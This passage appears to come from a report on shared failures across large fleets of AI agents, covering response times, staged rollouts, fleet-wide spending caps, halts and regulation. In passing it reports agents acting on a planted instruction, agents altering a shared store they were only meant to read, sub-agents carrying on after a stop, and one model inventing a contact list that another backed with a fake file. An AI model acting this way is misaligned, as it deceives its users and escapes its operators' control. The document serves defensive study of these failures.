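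The formula assumes that harm builds up at a steady rate, so a limit ten times as high gives people ten times as long. But when a failure spreads from copy to copy, a limit ten times as high adds only the time for about 3.3 doublings, which is 28 seconds at the early rate that Moore and colleagues measured for the Slammer worm. *Spread of the Slammer/Sapphire Worm*, a comment from Princeton University's technology policy centre (CITP), concluded that only a widely used automatic shutdown could hope to stop a worm like that.

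People also have practically no time to intervene if a single action is enough to cause serious harm, for example if an agent deletes the only copy of a database.

### How quickly people respond to an alert

The most useful measurements come from *What does good incident management look like?* by incident.io, a company that sells software for handling outages. The analysis covers more than 100,000 incidents at organisations ranging from ten-person start-ups to very large companies. On average, four to five minutes pass between the first alert and the first message a person writes in the incident's chat channel. The delay is nearly twice as long overnight and tends to be longer at larger organisations. The company's own staff take about a minute and a half.

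After writing a message, responders still have to find out whether the alert is real, and a failure can continue while they check. incident.io advises small and mid-sized companies to finish this check within 15 minutes of the alert, and large ones within 20. False alarms partly explain why it takes so long. As a rough benchmark, a large organisation gets 20 to 40 alerts for each real incident. If each incident sets off one alert, an engineer who assumes an alert is false will be right at least 95% of the time.

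The response times are medians, so an operator who plans around them will be too late in about half of all incidents. Some delays are far longer. At the typical company, the median time between internal updates during serious incidents is 30 minutes, but a few very long gaps raise the mean to 310 minutes.

These figures describe ordinary software faults, which engineers have often seen before. Engineers may need longer to understand why a fleet of agents has started behaving strangely.

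### How fast agents act

There seem to be no public measurements of how fast large fleets of agents act, but the speed at which models write gives a rough idea. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, puts the speed of several leading models at about 30 to 60 tokens (words or parts of words) a second.

At 40 tokens a second, an agent that writes 200 tokens for each action can act every five seconds. If it also writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning before each action, it acts about once a minute. Waiting for websites and other tools to respond slows it down further.

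These estimates can be far too low because an agent can write a short program that sends messages or deletes records thousands of times a minute, then run it with one command. For such an agent, r depends mainly on what its tools allow and hardly at all on how fast the model writes.

### How many copies can run at once

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates that OpenAI had the hardware to run about 7 million "digital workers" on GPT-5, a model it released in 2025. The 90% confidence interval runs from 400,000 to around 300 million.

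The calculation divides about 19 trillion tokens a day by the tokens needed for one person's daily work. If the model needs as many tokens as a person thinks in eight hours, roughly 240,000, the result is about 80 million workers. But on a set of software tasks, GPT-5 used 100,000 to 1 million tokens for what takes a person an hour, which gives 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two approaches.

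A digital worker in this sense is an amount of output, not a running copy. The 19 trillion tokens a day come to about 220 million a second. If each copy writes 35 tokens a second, that is enough for around 6 million copies writing at the same time.

Epoch AI's 2026 article also estimates that the world's stock of Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips at the end of 2025 could produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second when running a large open model. That is enough for 14 million to 570 million copies, each producing 35 tokens a second. The low end applies to agents that work with very long histories and documents, and the high end to short requests. These numbers are upper limits, because no single model gets all those chips.

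The same chips also limit both the number of copies and their speed. A provider that makes each copy write twice as fast can run at most about half as many, so N and r cannot both grow freely unless the provider adds hardware or makes the model more efficient.

### Two scenarios

All the numbers in these scenarios are invented. In both, an alarm sounds after 5 minutes, staff take 20 minutes to confirm the problem and decide what to do, and cutting off the agents' access takes another 5.

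| | Scenario 1: one retailer's refund agents | Scenario 2: payment agents at many companies |
|---|---|---|
| Copies (N) | 20,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Share that fails (f) | 5% | 30% |
| Actions a minute (r) | 0.5 | 2 |
| Harm per action (h) | $20 | $20 |
| Harm a minute | $10,000 | $12 million |
| Limit (H) | $500,000 | $50 million |
| Time to the limit (T) | 50 minutes | 4.2 minutes |
| Time to respond | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
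| **Window (W)** | **20 minutes** | **−25.8 minutes** |

The retailer has 20 minutes to spare, so its staff can make a mistake or wait for a manager to call back and still keep the loss under half a million dollars.

In Scenario 2, the loss reaches the $50 million limit less than a minute before the alarm sounds. By the time staff cut off the agents, it has reached $360 million, more than seven times the limit. Only a rule set in advance could have kept the loss below the limit. Half an hour is also an optimistic assumption, because many separate companies would have to realise that they have the same problem, or the model's provider would have to notice it for them.

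### Which inputs matter most

Doubling N, f, r or h halves the time to the limit. In Scenario 1, twice as many copies would cut that time to 25 minutes, and the retailer would respond five minutes too late. Halving the harm per minute would add 50 minutes to the window, while halving the response time would add only 15.

A faster response helps more in Scenario 2, where halving the response time gains 15 minutes and halving the harm per minute gains about four. Neither change is enough to stay within the limit. Staff would have to respond within just over four minutes, or the harm per minute would have to fall to about a seventh of its level in the scenario.

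The share of copies that fails, f, is the hardest input to estimate. An operator can count its copies and read their actions in a log, but f depends on a trigger that nobody has seen yet. In Scenario 1, the retailer has almost 42 hours before it reaches the limit if 0.1% of the copies fail, but only two and a half minutes if all of them do. An operator would therefore learn more about how long it has to intervene by measuring f in tests than by better estimating how many minutes its engineers need.

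### Why a slow failure can leave less time

A failure that does harm slowly is often hard to notice. SoftBank detected its failed switches within nine minutes, but the bug that deleted Claude Code's reasoning affected users for 15 days. Even slow harm leaves people no time to intervene if it reaches the limit before they detect it.

A smaller fault takes longer to do a given amount of harm, but the time needed to detect it can grow much faster. In the earlier formula for comparing two versions of an agent, detecting a drop half as large takes about four times as many tasks, although the drop takes only twice as long to do the same harm.

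Suppose a fleet completes a million tasks a day, and the operator knows from long experience that 80% of them succeed. The operator checks the results of 200 random tasks a day and wants to stop any fault before it causes 300,000 tasks to fail. The table compares a fault that lowers the success rate to 70% with one that lowers it to 79%, using the same chances of detection and false alarm as that formula.

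| | Large fault | Small fault |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks spoiled a day | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Time to the limit | 3 days | 30 days |
| Checks needed to detect it | About 140 | About 12,700 |
| Time to detect it | 17 hours | 63 days |
| Time left to decide and act | More than 2 days | None |

By the time the operator detects the small fault, it has spoiled more than 630,000 tasks, about nine times as many as the large fault spoils before it is detected. Checking 2,000 tasks a day would cut the detection time to just over six days and leave more than three weeks to act. The operator could manage that much checking if a program can do it, but checking the quality of legal or medical advice takes an expert's time.

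Users may report a fault before the statistics show it, as they did with GPT-4o and Claude Code. But each user sees only a small fraction of the running copies. Jellyfish Research's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency* found that 84% of the Claude Code users in its data ran only one or two agents at a time. A user whose single agent makes a mistake can't easily tell whether thousands of other copies made the same mistake that morning.

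People also have less time to intervene if a fault becomes harder to undo as time passes. After two months, other programmers may have built on an agent's bad code, and a company may have deleted its backups from before the fault began.

In the worst cases, failures happen too fast for people to intervene. The Slammer worm caused obvious trouble, but its victims had no useful time to respond. An abrupt failure leaves time to intervene only if its harm takes longer to build up than people take to respond.

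### What more capable agents would change

Companies will probably run more copies. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* put growth in computing spending at 4 times a year for Anthropic and 3 times a year for OpenAI. Some of that money pays for training, so it is only a rough guide to how many copies they run. Epoch AI's article on the compute crunch estimates that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size grows 3.4 times a year. If the number of refund agents in Scenario 1 grew at that rate for one year, the time to the limit would drop from 50 minutes to less than 15, which is half the time staff need to respond.

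People also leave more capable agents alone for longer. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures an agent's capability by its time horizon, which is how long a human expert would take to do tasks that the agent completes half the time. According to the educational organisation Globaia, this horizon rose from 2 seconds in 2019 to roughly 17 hours in April 2026, although METR considers measurements above 16 hours less reliable. An agent with a 17-hour horizon may finish in much less than 17 hours, because models write several times faster than people can think. But somebody who hands over two days' work is unlikely to check on it every five minutes, so failures take longer to detect.

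An owner who trusts an agent with bigger tasks also tends to give it wider permissions. Letting refund agents approve refunds of $200 instead of $20 shortens the time it takes to reach the limit as much as running ten times as many copies would.

Models could also become faster. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that by the end of 2027, a leading company will be able to run about a million superintelligent copies at 500 words a second each, using 6% of its computing power. That is more than ten times as fast as the leading models of May 2026. The projection is part of a scenario about very rapid progress, but if it came true, people would have far less time to intervene.

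Other limits on harm, such as a delay before payments become final, don't depend on how capable the agents are. If every payment in Scenario 2 could be cancelled for 30 minutes, staff who stopped the agents after half an hour could still cancel everything the agents had paid, and the window would grow from −25.8 minutes to +4.2. A delay of d minutes adds d minutes to the window regardless of how many copies are running, as long as someone can find and cancel the bad payments in time.

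A delay before payment does not help people intervene if the trade is already binding. In 2012, buyers paid for US shares three business days after a trade, but Knight Capital was committed as soon as each trade went through. Exchanges can sometimes reverse binding trades, as they did when they cancelled nearly 21,000 after the 2010 flash crash.

Rate limits also give people more time to intervene. A cap on the total value of refunds per minute limits how fast the harm can grow, no matter how many copies are running. Physical work can delay harm too. An agent can order materials for 105,000 units in a second, but a supplier may need days to load the trucks, which leaves time to call and cancel the order.

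A shortage of chips could act as an accidental rate limit. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens is growing by about ten times a year, much faster than supply, and notes that Anthropic has reduced users' quotas at peak hours. But the shortage may offer less protection than it seems to, because if computing becomes expensive, companies will save the largest models for their most valuable work, where mistakes may also do more damage.

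Better agents should also fail less often in everyday use, but f may still be large when a shared trigger arrives. Rarer failures can even slow people's response, because engineers get less practice and a larger share of alerts are false. If a large organisation now gets 30 alerts per real incident, and real incidents become ten times rarer while false alarms stay the same, it will get about 290 alerts per real incident.

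The time people have to intervene in fully digital, irreversible actions will probably shrink. Companies can multiply the number of copies every year, but people can't speed up their own decisions nearly as much. Agents could become much more capable without causing the same problem if their actions stayed reversible for an hour or a day, but their owners would have to wait that long for the actions to become final.

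AI could also speed up the response. *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026) discusses a proposal by Boris Tane, the founder of a company in this field, to make agents the first responders to outages. They would investigate each alert, fix what they could and call a person only for new problems. In Scenario 2, agents would keep the loss under the limit if they confirmed the fault and cut off access within four minutes of the trigger, which would also require an earlier alarm.

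Hochstein, who writes about software reliability, expects this to work in many cases but worries about the rest. The agents may try to repair a fault they don't understand and make it worse before anyone calls a person. That person would then have to understand the original fault, the failed repairs and the agents' behaviour, possibly while the agents are still making changes. Hochstein gives no example, but human engineers at Knight and Azure made things worse with hasty repairs. A responder that runs on the same model as the failing fleet may also share its blind spots.

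## Measures that slow, limit or stop a shared failure

If people can't respond in time, an operator has to set up its defences in advance. Some measures keep a trigger from reaching the whole fleet, some limit the harm while copies are failing, and some make the harm easier to undo. For each measure, the table gives a case from earlier sections where it helped or might have helped.

| When it acts | Measure | Case | What gets past it |
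|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Staged rollout | CrowdStrike's rule file | Faults that wait for a date or a rare use |
| Before | Tests with future dates | Azure's leap-day bug | Triggers nobody thought to test |
| During | Limits on connections | Messages that spread between agents | A trigger that reaches every copy directly |
| During | Fleet-wide cap | Knight's $2 million limit, which had no link to the router | Harm that the cap underestimates |
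| During | Automatic halt | The five-second pause in the flash crash | Failures that look like normal activity |
| During | Jitter | Tasks that all start on the hour | A certificate that expires everywhere at once |
| After | Reversible actions | Trades cancelled after the flash crash | Too many reversals at the same time |
| After | Recovery without the failed system | CrowdStrike's crashed computers | Backups that contain the same fault |
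| After | Spare staff | Waymo's remote operators | More requests than the staff can answer |

### How much a staged rollout can reveal

Suppose a provider runs a million copies and sends an update to 1% of them first. Each of these 10,000 copies does two tasks an hour, and the update has a fault that ruins one task in 100,000. The chance of at least one failure in n tasks is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e^(−qn)

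where q is the failure rate per task. The provider may still miss a failure that does occur, so the last column assumes that it hears about only one in ten.

| Observation time | Tasks | Chance that the fault has appeared | Chance that the provider has heard of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 20,000 | 18% | 2% |
| 5 hours | 100,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 15 hours | 300,000 | 95% | 26% |
| 1 day | 480,000 | 99% | 38% |
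| 1 week | 3,360,000 | Almost 100% | 97% |

In the first 15 hours, the fault ruins about three tasks, compared with about 300 if the whole fleet had received the update.

A 10% stage would reveal this fault ten times faster, after the same average number of ruined tasks. But if an update immediately broke every copy it reached, 100,000 copies would fail instead of 10,000. Keeping the first stage small limits the damage from severe faults, and observing it for longer helps to find rare ones.

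The formula assumes that every task has the same chance of failing. If a fault first appears on 29 February 2028, its failure rate is zero until that day, so the update passes every stage, including the last, and then all million copies fail together. Test copies with clocks set 30 days ahead would fail on 30 January, if they also do what triggers the fault. An attacker can also defeat a staged rollout by waiting until the update has reached every copy.

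Nagaraj and Lee treat staging as a way to reduce the share of the fleet exposed to a common shock. If the fault is still hidden when the rollout ends, that protection ends too. A permanent limit on permissions continues to protect after the rollout. In one of their examples, the average harm in the worst 5% of cases is about 0.30, on a scale where 1 means that every agent does the maximum irreversible harm. Their formula gives 0.04 if only a tenth of the agents are exposed to the common shock, for instance because the others lack permission to take the dangerous action.

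### Limits on connections

An operator can limit a cascade by dividing the fleet into groups that cannot reach one another. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, an outbreak with a branching ratio of 2 can reach about 80% of a connected fleet. With 16 separate groups, it reaches about 5%, because it stays in the group where it began. If an attacker starts an outbreak in every group, the outbreaks can again reach about 80% of the fleet.

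Agents can also persuade one another through ordinary messages, so it isn't enough to separate their passwords and tools. If the branching ratio through technical links is 0.8, an outbreak dies out. If messages add 0.4, the total is 1.2 and the outbreak can reach 31% of the fleet. This assumes that the two ratios can be added, which may overstate the spread.

Operators can be wrong about which connections exist. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) notes that the agents in the Hugging Face attack were meant to be isolated from one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages through a shared store of software components that they were supposed to read but not change.

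### A spending limit for the whole fleet

Limits on individual agents can leave the fleet as a whole almost unlimited. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) gives the example of a company with 50 purchasing agents. Each may place orders of up to $50,000, and the company wants to risk no more than $250,000 a day. If a warning about rising prices leads every agent to place one order at its limit, together they commit $2.5 million without breaking any rule.

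Mohammadi proposes a shared budget, run by a program that the agents cannot change. Before each order, the program estimates how much money the company could lose even after cancelling whatever it can. It adds this amount to a running total and refuses the order if the total would exceed $250,000. In Mohammadi's simulation, the company can recover 75% of an order's value on average, but the program charges 52% of the value to the budget as a precaution. The budget therefore allows about $481,000 of orders, with an average loss of about $120,000.

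When only individual agents had limits, losses exceeded the company's limit in all 300 runs and averaged 2.4 times that limit. Losses reached 9.7 times the limit with 200 agents and 48 times with 1,000. The shared budget kept average losses at about half the limit, regardless of the number of agents.

The budget let through only 14% of the orders in the rush, though the rush may have included some good purchases. Ordinary orders then had to wait until the budget was renewed. Letting a person approve up to 50 extra orders in each period allowed 93% of ordinary activity after the rush to go ahead, but put another $75,000 at risk.

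The budget works less well if the event that triggers the orders also makes them harder to cancel. For example, a supplier that would take back one order may refuse fifty on the same day. When the recoverable share fell from 75% to 25% during the rush, losses exceeded the limit in 59% of runs, although the budget's total still looked safe. Raising the charges during the rush helped only if the program reacted almost immediately, and a delay of ten time steps in the 50-step rush removed the benefit.

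Mohammadi also looked for shared triggers in published tests of real agents. In one set, agents with different tasks came across the same planted instruction, and in 84% of runs on average, they took the same type of external action, such as a payment or a deletion. This figure roughly indicates what share of a fleet one trigger can affect. It may be too high, because the action types are broad and some agents' own tasks may have called for the same type of action.

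### What an automatic halt should measure

A halt triggered by losses can come too late. Mohammadi tested one that stopped the purchasing agents when their losses reached the company's limit. With instant information, losses ended at 1.03 times the limit, but when the information arrived 50 time steps late, they ended at 2.2 times the limit, hardly better than with no halt.

Monitoring is more useful when it tracks something that changes before losses do. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) suggests watching for a sudden rise in transactions between agents, for one group taking an unusual share of resources, and for agents creating new tools unusually fast. The response would escalate from higher fees or rate limits for the fastest agents to a pause of all non-essential activity. The proposal does not specify how to set the thresholds, and a busy shopping day could cause a false alarm because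 transactions rise then too. Knight lacked a check that compared the orders leaving its system with those entering it. Such a check avoids this problem because a busy day raises both numbers.

False alarms can make a halt too expensive. Suppose a monitor checks a fleet once a minute and wrongly halts it once in 100,000 checks, or about five times a year. In the previous section's example of payment agents at many companies, a halt at the $50 million limit would save about $310 million. If such a failure happens once in ten years, the halt saves an average of $31 million a year, so it is worth having only if each false alarm costs less than about $6 million.

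Slowing the agents instead of stopping them makes a false alarm less disruptive. If the system cut them to a tenth of their speed when losses reached the $50 million limit, the loss would grow to about $81 million by the time staff stopped them, compared with $360 million without any automatic measure.

The operator also has to decide when to restart. A five-second pause was enough in the flash crash, but a pause doesn't fix a flaw in a model. *Distributional AGI Safety* would allow full operation only after somebody has classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it. Under that rule, an unexplained false alarm could keep a fleet idle for days. Restarting a few agents at a time would shorten the wait and avoid the kind of backlog that delayed Amazon's recovery. A manager who loses sales during a halt has a reason to restart too early, so it is safer if somebody else also has to agree.

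### Where to stop an agent

An agent's parts often run on machines that belong to different companies. Perez lists six places where somebody can intervene to stop an agent, but intervening at any one of them does not stop every part.

| Place | Who usually controls it | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Model provider | Instructions already sent |
| Connections to tools | Company using the agent | Attempts through another tool or route |
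| Server running the agent's program | That company or its cloud provider | The same program, restarted elsewhere |
| Servers running the model | Model provider | The agent's program and its pending actions |
| Computer chips | Chip maker or regulator | Chips already in use, since export controls cover only their purchase |
| Power supply | Utility or data centre | Effects outside the data centre |

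The best first step depends on the harm. With payment agents, blocking payments first makes sense because it also stops payments the agents have requested but not completed. Cutting the power could destroy the logs that investigators need.

Stopping a lead agent may not stop the agents it has launched. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that these agents can carry on with their tasks unsupervised. The report recommends giving each running agent its own identity, which would also help an operator check that all of them have stopped.

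A halt can also affect far more users than necessary. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, as Perez describes. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It then restored access in stages. One of the models, Fable 5, became available worldwide again on 1 July, after Anthropic trained a filter against the method of bypassing safeguards that the government had cited. No shared failure had occurred, but users with no connection to the order lost access for up to 19 days. A provider that can suspend one kind of use, such as payments, can respond without withdrawing the whole model.

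### Undoing harm and working without the agents

Reid and colleagues recommend saving an agent's state periodically so that an operator can restore it to a point before the failure. Restoring the agent may not be enough if the fault has also spread to shared files. In AI Village, a public experiment with agents from several companies, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When it asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for it, although people repeatedly told them there was no list. Resetting their memories without deleting the file would probably have restarted the search.

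Recovery tools should still work after the fleet has failed. Many computers that crashed in the CrowdStrike outage could not download the corrected file. A company whose agents also manage its software updates could have a similar problem, so its staff need their own logins and a copy of the last working version, stored where the agents cannot change it. Staff can test these backups by switching the agents off for an hour.

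Spare staff can keep the most urgent work going. Suppose a company's agents handle 10,000 requests a day, and its staff can handle 1,000. After a two-day halt, 18,000 requests are waiting. If the agents can then handle 12,000 a day, they need another nine days to catch up. The staff therefore need a way to pick out the requests that cannot wait.

Hiring emergency workers from an agency is cheaper than keeping spare staff, but it can fail for the same reason as Waymo's remote assistance. An agency with enough people for one client at a time can't help fifty clients at once when their AI agents all run on the same failed model.

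### One model or several?

Suppose a model has a 2% chance each month of developing a serious fault. A company that uses only this model can expect all its agents to fail together about once every four years. If it divides its agents equally among three such models with independent faults, all three fail in the same month only about once in 10,000 years. But at least one fails in almost 6% of months, so staff handle about three times as many incidents, each affecting a third of the agents.

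Now suppose a quarter of each model's faults come from a cause that affects all three, such as a false claim on a popular website. The whole fleet then fails about once every 17 years. Using three models makes a total failure four times rarer, which is a useful improvement but far smaller than the company would expect if it assumed the models failed independently.

Ghanem proposes a way to measure shared blind spots when one model checks another's work. The tester divides the checker's miss rate on the other model's errors by its miss rate on errors from other sources. If the checker misses 30% of the other model's errors and 10% of the rest, the ratio is 3, which suggests shared blind spots. A ratio of 1 suggests independence. The two sets of errors have to be equally hard to spot, or the ratio will partly measure difficulty.

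Using a mix of different models may not prevent a shared failure. The false contact list in AI Village spread among agents from different companies. Perez had two models from different laboratories classify incidents of AI harm, then checked 24 of the harder or more serious cases on which the models agreed and changed five of the classifications.

Nagaraj and Lee conclude that financial stability requires less dependence on any single model. But reducing that dependence doesn't reduce the extra risk from agents copying one another more under stress. In their simulation, separating the agents into 16 groups that face stress independently removed about four fifths of this extra risk.

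Each extra model also needs its own instructions, tests and staged rollouts. A company with one model can fix an error in every copy with one correction, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, but a company with three models may have to check the same correction three times. If one of the three fails and its agents switch to the other two, each of those has to handle 50% more work. The providers may not have the capacity if many customers switch at once.

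A second model is most useful as a check on irreversible actions and as a tested backup for essential work. For many other tasks, simple rules that don't depend on a language model work better, such as a spending limit or a comparison of two sets of records. These rules cost less to maintain and aren't affected by text that misleads the agents.

### AI systems as first responders

AI responders can act within the few minutes a shared failure may leave. Ghanem reports that AI systems working without human help found 54 of 63 planted security flaws in the final of a 2025 US government competition. They produced acceptable repairs for 68% of the flaws they found. Hugging Face's security team and AI agents stopped the attack on the company before anyone knew where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

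A responder that runs on the same model as the fleet shares its blind spots. It may also fail in the same outage or read the same malicious message in the logs it is investigating. Running the responder on another provider's servers prevents a shared outage, but it may still make the same mistakes as the fleet. An operator can use Ghanem's ratio to test for shared mistakes before an incident.

Ghanem judges how much freedom to give AI by an action's consequences, whether people can reverse and verify it, how urgent it is, and whether an attacker might exploit it. By these criteria, an AI responder could pause payments without approval, since doing so is urgent and usually easy to reverse, but should need approval to rewrite the fleet's instructions or restart the agents. Requiring approval would prevent an AI version of the hasty repairs at Knight and Azure, though a mistaken pause can still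 be expensive. Ghanem would also keep a person who has the authority to halt the whole system, in case every automatic check has the same fault.

### Rules on fleet-wide failure

Perez examined 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. Three of these cover AI systems that are already running: the EU's AI Act, a Korean law and a Vietnamese law. None provides for stopping an agent in several places at once.

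The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or a similar procedure. A company that uses such a system must suspend it if it has reason to think that the system presents a risk, and *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* describes this duty as absolute. But each company decides only about its own copies, so a flaw in a model that a thousand companies use may require a thousand separate decisions. The European Commission can order the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict or withdraw it, and can fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, nobody has to confirm that every copy has stopped. The deadlines for reporting serious incidents range from two to 15 days, which is much too long for a failure like Knight Capital's.

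No US AI law lets an authority stop a running system. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require large developers to be able to stop their models, cut off access or suspend one pattern of use. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order these steps after certain incidents.

Better laws would not be enough if operators lack the technical means to stop a system. Perez found that nobody stopped the AI system in about 80% of 1,213 incidents. For most kinds of system, the usual obstacle was a lack of legal or institutional authority. But among highly autonomous systems, there were 35 cases where a stop was possible in principle but unavailable, and in 30 of them the technology was missing. Most of those 30 systems were vehicles or robots, and six were software agents.

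British financial regulation comes closer to treating shared dependence as a risk in itself. The Treasury can designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the financial system. The supplier must then assess its resilience every year, test how it would cope with disruption and practise its response. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, major AI providers were expected to be designated by the end of 2026. A parliamentary committee has also called for AI-specific stress tests. The FCA's Mills Review recommends that the regulator use its own AI agents to detect problems across many firms. Those agents would also need testing for shared blind spots.

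Most proposals to limit total risk come from researchers. Nagaraj and Lee want firms to record which agents share a model, to count the risk of a shared fault in full however many agents they run, and to retest the whole fleet whenever the model changes. Mohammadi's budget would add a hard limit, but it works only where one system can monitor and block every agent's actions. Reid and colleagues point out that a company loses this control once its agents deal with those of other organisations. A model's provider receives requests from all its customers but usually doesn't know how much money depends on each one, so a limit across companies would require the provider and its customers to share information they now keep to themselves.
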